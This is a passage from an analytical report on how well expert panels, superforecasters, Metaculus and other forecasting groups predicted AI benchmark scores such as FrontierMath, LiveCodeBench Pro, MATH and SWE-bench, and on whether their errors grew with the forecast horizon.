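| End of 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% | 77% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% | Over 100% | 94% by September 2026 |

The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. At five months, the experts' forecast was nine points too low, but the result was just inside the range they had given. There was no sign of the short-run overshoot that Amara's law predicts. Another group of forecasters did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast was about right on FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

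By September 2026, the experts' forecast for the end of 2027 was already at least 39 points too low, and their forecast for 2030 was at least 19 points too low. Scores stop at 100%, so a forecast of 75% can be at most 25 points too low. The smaller figure for 2030 therefore does not mean that the longer forecast was better.

Measured in time, the panel's error grows steeply with the horizon. The best score was still 29% on 10 November 2025, so AI passed the 31% forecast for the end of that year less than two months early. It passed the 55% forecast for 2027 at least 15 months early and the 75% forecast for 2030 at least 51 months early. As a share of the time from forecast to target date, the error was less than a third for 2025, at least half for 2027 and more than three-quarters for 2030. If the panel's only mistake had been to assume a constant rate of progress that was too low, these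 shares would have been about equal.

The panel also expected progress to slow down. This is easiest to see in the odds (the number of problems solved for each one unsolved), which have no upper limit. The experts' median forecasts imply that the odds would multiply by about 2.5 a year until the end of 2025, by 1.65 a year over the next two years, and by 1.35 a year after that. In fact, they grew more than 20-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Some panellists with low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over and that the S-shaped curve was flattening. Others doubted that language models could do advanced mathematics at all, or that companies would care enough about the test to keep improving. The straight line, which took none of these arguments into account, was also too low but came closer than the median expert at both of the first two dates.

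The score passed both of the later forecasts in a single burst of progress in 2026, so the forecast with the later date necessarily had the larger error in months. The three dates are therefore not three separate confirmations that errors grow with distance. This panel was much too slow about mathematics over the medium term, but this question alone is not enough to tell whether people's errors generally grow with distance or whether 2026 was an unusual year.

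The exact score is also somewhat uncertain. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Epoch AI reported uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. It judged that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. The panel's rules require a score on the April 2025 version if Epoch AI changes the problems, and allow the organisers to adjust a score if a model has trained on the answers. Lowering the score by ten points would still leave AI well above both the 55% and the 75% forecasts.

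### Programming and longer tasks

From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. AI had therefore beaten the 2026 forecast by a year and the 2030 forecast by five years.

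An error that shows up this quickly comes mostly from misjudging the present. The panellists underestimated what AI could already do, or what companies were about to release, rather than the pace of progress. This kind of mistake makes forecasts too low at all horizons.

The percentages also come from very few problems. A reader commenting on the results noted that the set had 15 problems, and that each of the four best models had solved one when the panel answered. Together, the four had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set of that size, 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight, so the panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 are three problems apart. The test's publishers replace the problems regularly, and the panel's question counts the best score on any set. An easy set or a lucky run can therefore raise the result, but a hard set can't lower it, so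 a forecast is more likely to be too low. The panel was too slow here, but its five-year error is less meaningful than it looks.

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel turned to the METR task time horizon, at a success rate of 80%. The figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

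| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year, but 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. Todd, who had joined the panel in 2025, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and wrote in October that this seemed on track. If he is right, the experts' forecast, made eight months ahead, will have been 2.6 hours too low.

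As with LiveCodeBench Pro, part of the error came from the starting point. The published figure of 1.5 hours doubled during the survey because METR had tested a newer model, so many panellists were extrapolating from an outdated number. Benchmark results always lag behind the best models, and even a short lag matters when progress is fast.

The forecasts of when the time horizon will reach eight hours imply another slowdown. To rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 in December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. To then reach eight hours in 2030, the experts' median date, it would have to double only once every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months for this later period, and the public's imply over seven years. These comparisons are rough, because medians for two questions can come from different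 people, and because people may answer differently when asked for a year than when asked for a level. But the change of pace is so large that the wording probably doesn't explain all of it. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months from its level in May 2026, it would reach eight hours early in 2027, about three years before the experts' median date.

In 2022, the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts on all four AI results, but in 2026 they expected AI to do eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. The panel also rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040, in its first survey and again in 2026, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

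These revisions came from the same people, unlike most in the AI Impacts surveys, so a change in who answered cannot explain them. But a single revision cannot show whether forecasters had been slow to react or had learned something new in a year of fast progress. Checking the forecasts against the outcome will not help either, because the organisers consider the question too subjective to resolve.

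### Forecasts for 2030 already passed

Four of the median expert's benchmark forecasts for 2026 or later had fallen by September 2026, two of them for the end of 2030:

| Median expert forecast | AI had passed it by | Early by at least |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 55% at the end of 2027 | September 2026 | 15 months |
| FrontierMath, 75% at the end of 2030 | September 2026 | 51 months |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 14% in 2026 | December 2025 | 12 months |
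| LiveCodeBench Pro, 33% at the end of 2030 | December 2025 | 60 months |

In a fifth case, scores have almost certainly passed the panel's forecast for 2027 already. The panel's third survey asked about the average of the best scores by closed models (those with unpublished weights) on four tests: the main FrontierMath set, a harder FrontierMath set, the programming test SWE-bench Verified and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The average was 30% in September 2025, and the median expert expected 35% at the end of that year, 50% at the end of 2027 and 70% at the end of 2030. The rise on the main FrontierMath set alone, from 25% to 94%, lifts the average to 47%. The other three scores would need a combined gain of only 11 points to pass the 2027 forecast, and about 91 points to pass the 2030 forecast.

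The two forecasts for 2030 that have already been surpassed are not a fair sample of the panel's forecasts for that year. The results are censored, because until 2030 is over a forecast can only be shown to be too slow. People also first check the questions where something striking has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, drew attention to LiveCodeBench Pro because a new model had just beaten the forecast.

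This objection does not apply to FrontierMath, because the panel also estimated the probability of an early result. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 70% at the end of 2027. More than a year before that date, the score had reached 94%, which is a clear miss by the panel's own probabilities, whatever happens to its other forecasts. The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro is weaker because it rests on a median forecast for 2026 and 15 problems.

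Some forecasts may stay in dispute even after AI appears to have met them. The median superforecaster in the fifth survey expected AI to beat the human standard on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and argues that people and AI do best together, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to this view being called "bullish". By 2026 some AI systems were close to the human standard, but *The copier line* notes that the institute took the overlapping margins of error as a sign of parity more than of a clear AI lead.

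The panel's forecasts that AI will average 70% on the four tests and that it will handle eight-hour tasks by 2030 are still open. Its forecasts of AI use at work and company revenue are about deployment, and those about AGI and the Millennium Prize Problems run to 2040 or later. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, including those on the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air. The results will show whether the forecasters who were too hopeful about climate technology over two years were also too hopeful over about eight.

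## The Metaculus record

Researchers chose the members of the panels and surveys, but anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Three studies have scored the site's AI questions, and two of them checked whether the forecasts were too fast or too slow. Nearly all the questions they scored concerned events less than two years away.

### How the site works

According to Metaculus, its main figure, the Community Prediction, is the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more. For years the site also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result away from the middle to offset biases that crowds tend to share.

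Any user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the ones that go live. Some questions ask for the probability of an event, others for a number or a date. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), a typical question about a number, asked for the best score in February 2023 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. Forecasting opened in February 2021 and closed that April, so the final forecast was made 22 months ahead. The Community Prediction was 62.8 and the result was 65.4.

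Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they try to follow its written terms. They resolve it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if one of its assumptions fails. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score, so forecasts on them drop out of the record. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked how well a model would predict a standard collection of text by the end of 2024. Administrators annulled the question in January 2025, so a forecast from three years earlier was never scored.

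### Fewer breakthroughs than expected

Dillon's July 2021 analysis covered 64 resolved questions. The seven that asked for dates and the 16 that asked for numbers showed no clear bias. The other 41 asked whether some development in AI would happen by a deadline, and Dillon used the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. The median forecasts implied that 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did, so the probabilities were about 16 percentage points too high on average.

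If the questions were independent, unbiased forecasts would produce 11 or fewer successes about 2.5% of the time. But AI results tend to arrive together, and with a correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes, a shortfall this large would occur about one time in six. Dillon thought the evidence for a bias towards faster progress was weak.

Leaving out any questions still pending doesn't explain the shortfall, because that would have raised the share of successes among the resolved ones. The result therefore modestly supports the short-run half of Amara's law, though only over a very short range. The median horizon of the yes-or-no questions was 77 days.

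The problem did not show up in the crowd's Brier score, which was 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 that Dillon calculated for perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities.

### Better than chance

In 2023, critics claimed that Metaculus did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus replied with a review of 64 such questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would have scored 0.33 on average.

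For the other 88 questions, the review used the continuous ranked probability score. This treats each forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, such as whether the value will be below 60, below 61 and so on, and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better. The Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

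The critics had relied on a score of 0.237, which came from a smaller set of questions. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd and found that it would score worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. Forecasters with good judgment can still get a mediocre score when the questions are hard.

The review shows that the forecasts contained real information about AI. But it averaged each forecast's score over the time the question was open, which mixes early forecasts with later, easier ones. It also used squared errors, which don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

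### The AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with prize money and 111 AI questions, whose horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions were about values on fixed dates, so fast progress could not make them resolve early.

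Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and found the percentile at which the result fell. On COCO in June 2021, for example, the median forecast was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. The median was only 2% off, but the forecasters had put half their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, so the result fell at the 97th percentile. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where a lower number means more progress, so a high percentile always means that forecasters underestimated progress and a low one that they overestimated it.

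Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no bias. Separating the subjects revealed biases in opposite directions. The averages and errors in the table come from Prieto's results for individual questions:

| Subject | Questions | Average percentile (95% interval) | Median error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 (52–74) | 0.6% too low |
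| Computing power | 10 | 24 (8–40) | 18% too high |
| Publication counts | 17 | 23 (13–32) | 10% too high |
| Economic measures | 10 | 37 (21–54) | 1% too high |

Benchmark results beat the median forecast on 20 questions, fell short on eight and were about equal to it on four. Where AI did better than forecast, the error was never more than about 8%. The forecasters' main mistake was being too confident that scores would stay near their current level. On several questions, months passed without a new record, the forecast settled near the existing one, and somebody published a better result after the question closed.

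Two of the ten questions on computing power were about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy. The forecast for January 2022 was three times too high, because supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had raised prices. Without these two questions, the average percentile for computing power rises only from 24 to 30, so they explain only part of the overshoot. But Prieto doubts that some of the other questions are very relevant to AI. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

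Forecasters also overestimated the number of new research papers on natural language processing. They predicted about 9,600 for the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100. They had apparently assumed that exponential growth would continue, but growth slowed. Exponential growth bias would have led them to predict too few papers.

Seven of the ten economic forecasts were within about 5% of the result. The two largest misses were forecasts for February 2023. After share prices fell, the forecast for the price of a technology share fund was 64% too high, and the forecast for the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was 75% too high. The overall overshoot on economic questions could easily be due to chance.

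Prieto suggests that AI may have advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind. The statistical evidence for a difference between benchmarks and the other subjects is fairly strong, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker, because share prices and supercomputers are poor measures of AI's practical effects. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 tests and indexes, several of them more than once, so they provide fewer independent results than were assumed in calculating the table's intervals.

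The evidence from an earlier set of late 2019 and early 2020 Metaculus questions is inconclusive. Prieto found no bias on the 34 that had resolved, but they were too few to divide by subject.

### Under one year and about two

Prieto also tested whether forecasts were worse at longer horizons, measured from the day a question closed to the day it resolved. Most questions had horizons of about a year or less, and the rest about two years. Prieto found no strong evidence that the longer-range forecasts were worse, even after allowing for differences between subjects.

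This test measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not the direction of their errors. It used the log score, which depends on the probability density a forecaster placed on the actual result, regardless of which side of the median that result fell on. The test also does not rule out a sizeable loss of accuracy at longer horizons. The estimated effect of each extra day was between −0.002 and +0.002 points. Over the roughly 550 days between the shortest horizons and those near two years, the lower limit implies a loss of 1.1 points, which is more than the forecasts' average score of 0.7.

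The percentiles can show direction. Grouping the same 69 questions by horizon gives these averages, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Subject | 4–9 months | 10–12 months | 22–24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 77 (11) | 65 (10) | 47 (11) |
| Computing power | 21 (4) | 6 (2) | 37 (4) |
| Publication counts | 34 (6) | 20 (6) | 13 (5) |
| Economic measures | 52 (4) | 47 (3) | 8 (3) |
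| All | 53 (25) | 44 (21) | 33 (23) |

Overall, the forecasts were about right over a few months and too fast over nearly two years. Benchmark forecasts were clearly too slow at short horizons, and this bias disappeared at longer ones. Both shifts are the opposite of Amara's law, under which forecasts go from too fast towards too slow as the horizon grows. But the longest horizon is only about two years, so the table cannot show what happens over ten.

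SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about short texts, illustrates the change. Forecasters expected the best score to be 90.7% in June 2021, 91.1% in January 2022 and 91.9% in February 2023. It was 90.9% on all three dates, slightly above the first forecast and below the other two. The best score also did not change between January 2022 and February 2023 on four of the eight other tests and indexes with questions for both dates.

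AI as a whole was still advancing during those months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. More likely, the forecasts overshot because researchers had lost interest in some older tests or had little room left to improve on them. Forecasts for 2023 had more time to be affected by this than forecasts for 2021. The drift towards overshoot may therefore reflect the choice of tests and the fall in technology shares more than a habit of expecting too much over two years.

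### Questions resolved since 2023

No published study seems to have repeated Prieto's test on questions that resolved in 2025 or 2026. Metaculus's recent comparisons mostly measure how well AI systems forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional human forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems in May 2026.

A few results are available for individual questions. One tournament question was about miniImageNet, a test in which a model learns to recognise a category from a single picture. The forecast for December 2024, nearly four years after the tournament began, was 88.1%, and the result was 86.1%. The forecast was too high at a medium horizon, but the best score had not changed since February 2023, so the miss probably has the same cause as the one on SQuAD.

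More recently, Metaculus forecasters also overestimated progress on FrontierMath. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, with half the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast was 25 points too high. The expert panel forecast the same quantity a few months after the Metaculus forecast and was about nine points too low. When the Metaculus question was new, OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the record from 2% to 24%, and the forecasters may have expected more jumps like it. Only 15 people had answered, so this miss is weak evidence about the wider crowd.

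Some longer forecasts from the tournament are about to resolve. In Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), users forecast the value of an index of image-recognition results on 14 December 2026. Their median forecast is 204, and the index stood at 129 in February 2023. Users could change their answers until February 2025, so the final median is not a six-year forecast. A fair test of a six-year forecast would need the crowd's median from early 2021.

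### The moving date of general AI

Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will appear. According to The Decoder, weakly general AI must do a range of tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, including solving the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do all the tasks and be able to explain how it works. The question on general AI adds harder requirements, which Longterm Wiki lists as a demanding Turing test, two benchmarks of knowledge and programming, and assembling a complicated model car.

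The median date for weakly general AI once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. In December 2024, the median for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. According to Metaculus, it had moved to September 2027 by the second half of 2026, and the question was still open.

The median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI moved later in 2025, then earlier in 2026. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. By October the median was June 2033, according to figures displayed with a related question by Anthony (2020), and Longterm Wiki recorded April 2033 in February 2026. Later in 2026 the median moved to November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

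Over roughly a year and a half, the median for general AI moved later by about seven months. This shift does not show that the crowd had been too optimistic in early 2025, because even a perfect forecaster's date can move later while the event has not happened. The reversals also do not suggest that the revisions were predictable.

A change in an open forecast is weaker evidence than a resolution because it compares one opinion with another. If the crowd moves its date from 2042 to 2026, the old date may have been too late, the new one too early, or both. The group of forecasters can also change. The general AI question had about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,900 in the second half of 2026, and the recency weighting gives newcomers extra influence.

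The median date of January 2026 for weakly general AI was too early under the question's rules, because the month passed without a resolution. One such miss is weak evidence. If the question resolves in September 2027, the January 2026 median will have been 20 months too early and the October 2042 median 15 years too late. The difference would reflect the crowd's change of mind about AI in the year or so between the two forecasts, rather than an effect of the horizon, although it would resemble Amara's law in that the nearer date was too early and the distant one too late.

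## Forecasts of benchmark scores

The expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low, while two of the three Metaculus forecasts for SQuAD 2.0 were slightly too high. Errors in percentage points depend partly on how high scores already are when the forecast is made. AI had yet to solve most of FrontierMath when the panel answered, but it already got about 91% of SQuAD right, so its SQuAD score couldn't rise much further however fast AI improved.

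### Percentages and log-odds

Most tests mix easy and hard questions, so if an AI system's ability rises steadily, its score traces an S-shaped curve. A weak system solves only the few easiest questions, and early improvements add little to its score. Once it can handle questions of medium difficulty, a similar improvement adds many points. Near the top, only the hardest questions remain, and the score levels off.

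A simple conversion straightens the curve. If p is the share of questions a system gets right, the odds are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds:

Log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%, with no upper or lower limit. In the simplest model of testing, a system of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))). The log-odds equal a − d, so equal steps in ability give equal steps in log-odds. A system that starts at log-odds of −4, or about 2%, and gains 1 each year scores 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in the following years. The same yearly step in log-odds adds about three percentage points at first, 23 in the middle and three at the end.

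Scores can cross the steep part of the curve very quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, an increase of 4.0 in log-odds.

The model is only approximate. Someone who guesses at random on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, gets about 25%, so the real floor is above zero. Faulty questions can also put the real ceiling below 100%.

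### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests, including MATH and MMLU. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted what the best scores would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the same people answered the same question at horizons from ten months to nearly four years. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when they began.

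| MATH record on 30 June | Forecast, August 2021 | Result | Level error (points) | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | −1.9 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | −48.6 | −2.2 |
| 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% | −38.6 or lower | −1.6 or lower |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | −42.8 or lower | −2.8 or lower |

A record score can't go down, so the 2023 result is also a minimum for 2024. The minimum for 2025 is the outcome of Barnett's Metaculus question about 1 January 2025, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

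All four forecasts were much too low. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that the forecasters thought a score above 20% in June 2022 was extremely unlikely. Even so, they expected faster progress than Steinhardt did.

Measured in log-odds, the longest forecast was the least accurate, but most of its known error came from the first ten months. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.7 in that time, and the actual rise was 2.6. Over the following three years they expected a further rise of 2.0, but the actual rise was at least 2.9, so they underestimated the pace by at least 30%.

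The jump came from Minerva, a Google language model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the ten-month forecast would have been about six points too high and the longer forecasts would still have been far too low, in line with Amara's law. Minerva also passed the forecast for 2023 a year early and the forecast for 2024 two years early, so this single jump made the errors, measured in months, grow with the horizon. A single jump had the same effect on the expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath.

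The ten-month forecasts for the other tests had smaller errors. The forecast for MMLU was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. On a test of recognising actions in videos, the forecast was 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. Progress was slower than forecast only on a test with images altered to fool the AI, where the forecast was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, and the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, so overconfidence and lack of effort may have contributed. But they probably don't explain a miss as large as the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that score in 2022.

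### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting benchmark scores for June 2023, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. If scores on MATH kept rising at their recent pace of 2.9 points a month, they would reach 85.1%. Because scores on other benchmarks had often slowed after an initial burst, he also tried 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. The actual score was 69.6%. Extending the trend in log-odds would have given 89%, the least accurate of the three forecasts, because that method counts the jump from the Minerva model as ordinary progress.

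| Forecast made in July 2022 | Hypermind | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | About 83% | 86.4% |
| MATH, June 2025 | – | 88% | At least 94.8% |

Hypermind's forecasters predicted a MATH score for June 2023 that was 49 points too low when they forecast 22 months ahead. At 11 months ahead, after learning a lot from Minerva, they were less than six points too low. On MMLU, though, the result was again far outside the range they had thought plausible.

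The Metaculus forecasts for MATH look more like Amara's law, since they were four points too high at 11 months and at least seven points too low at three years. But the 11-month forecast for MMLU was too low, and the one for MATH was too high only because a better result was excluded. As Steinhardt explains in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the paper that set the record also contained a method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, Metaculus would have been about six points too low.

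Steinhardt's forecasts did nearly as well as Metaculus's. He ranked the experts and superforecasters of the 2022 tournament below both, and Hypermind last. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had listed most of the improvements behind the MATH record in advance, but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

### The AI Digest survey

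*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, including the best scores on five tests, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. Most found the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the combined forecast of AI researchers in 2023 was 2047, so one might expect them to overestimate progress.

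FrontierMath was one of the five tests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems and scores improvement on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve fixing software bugs, and people had checked the tasks for errors. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

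| Test | Starting score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, so the group was not badly overconfident. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but were about equally accurate.

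The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. These errors partly offset each other in the combined median of 40%.

Measured in log-odds, the forecasters expected almost the same improvement on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They expected a rise of 1.06 on SWE-bench Verified (from 71.7% to 88%) and 1.11 on Cybench (from 35% to 62%). The actual rise was about half as large as expected on SWE-bench Verified (0.51, to 80.9%) and about twice as large as expected on Cybench (2.14, to 82%).

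But both starting scores were wrong. The 71.7% for SWE-bench Verified was o3's best result from five attempts at each problem, and Binksmith and colleagues counted only single attempts. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. For Cybench, the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If the gains people expected are added to the correct starting scores, the forecasts become 83% for SWE-bench Verified and 71% for Cybench. The SWE-bench Verified forecast would have been only two points too high, and the Cybench forecast 11 points too low instead of 20.

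This correction assumes that people reasoned from the figures in the survey. Some who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified apparently used the older figure of 55%. But the correction suggests that forecasts were too high more because the starting score was misleading than because people expected AI to improve too fast.

The forecasters' explanations suggest other causes too. Some people forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies compete on it, or because scores tend to rise quickly after a slow start. Some forecast low scores on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from earlier results.

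The scenario *AI 2027* also overshot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the scenario predicted a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. In log-odds, the actual rise was about a sixth of the predicted one. This result is not independent of the survey's, because Lifland worked on both forecasts and both started from a score of about 72%.

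### Floors, ceilings and horizons

These cases suggest that people's forecasts are too high when a test is nearly solved and too low when it is mostly unsolved. Forecasts that are unbiased in log-odds would also show this pattern if their errors were measured in percentage points. Suppose someone forecasts log-odds of 2, or 88%, and the result is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower. The score will be 95% or 73%, which averages 84%, so the forecast is four points too high on average. With the same uncertainty, a forecast of 12% means a score of 27% or 5%, which averages 16%, so the forecast is four points too low on average.

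This could easily look like an effect of the forecast horizon. Scores on any one test move towards the ceiling over time, so the average error in percentage points will tend to be too low at short horizons and too high at long ones, the reverse of Amara's law. Combining different tests can make forecasts seem to follow Amara's law instead. The AI Digest one-year forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and the expert panel's five-year forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was too low. But when people made these forecasts, AI had already solved most of SWE-bench Verified and little of FrontierMath.

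The 100% ceiling on scores also hides large errors, as it did in the expert panel's forecast for 2030. In August 2025, Todd forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The 2026 forecast is already at least 62 points too low, but the 2030 forecast can be at most three points too low.

Log-odds make it possible to check whether the forecasters themselves were biased near the floor or the ceiling. The table lists forecasts made about a year ahead from Hypermind and the AI Digest survey, ordered by starting score. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the starting scores are the ones the forecasters were given.

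| Test and period | Starting score | Expected step in log-odds | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021–22 | 7% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| MMLU, 2021–22 | 44% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MATH, 2022–23 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU, 2022–23 | 67.5% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 72% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

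AI improved more than forecast in seven of the eight cases, though only slightly more on FrontierMath. The exception, SWE-bench Verified, had the highest starting score, but correcting that score nearly eliminates the forecast's overshoot. MMLU started almost as high in 2022, and forecasters expected only about a fifth of the actual improvement. Percentage points exaggerate the difference between tests near the floor and tests near the ceiling, and these cases provide little evidence that forecasters have one bias for low scores and another for high scores.

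The eight cases are also not fully independent, because the same few language models set many of the records. Still, most forecasts made only a year ahead were too low, which contradicts the short-run half of Amara's law.

### Faulty questions and missing results

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the answer key, or tests that reject correct solutions. A forecaster who overlooks these faults will predict too high a score near the ceiling, even with a perfect view of AI's abilities. Epoch AI puts the error rate on SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%. It doubts that these errors kept the best score near 80%, because the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast was 88%, higher than even that combined figure. If 10% of the problems were impossible, a model would have to solve 98% of the rest to score 88%. On that assumption, the actual gain in log-odds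 on the valid problems was a third of the expected gain, instead of half.

Training on a test's questions raises scores without a matching rise in ability, which makes forecasts look too slow. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* follows the rules of Steinhardt's contest, which excluded models that had trained specifically on MMLU data. Outsiders often can't check what a company has trained on. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to its problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back.

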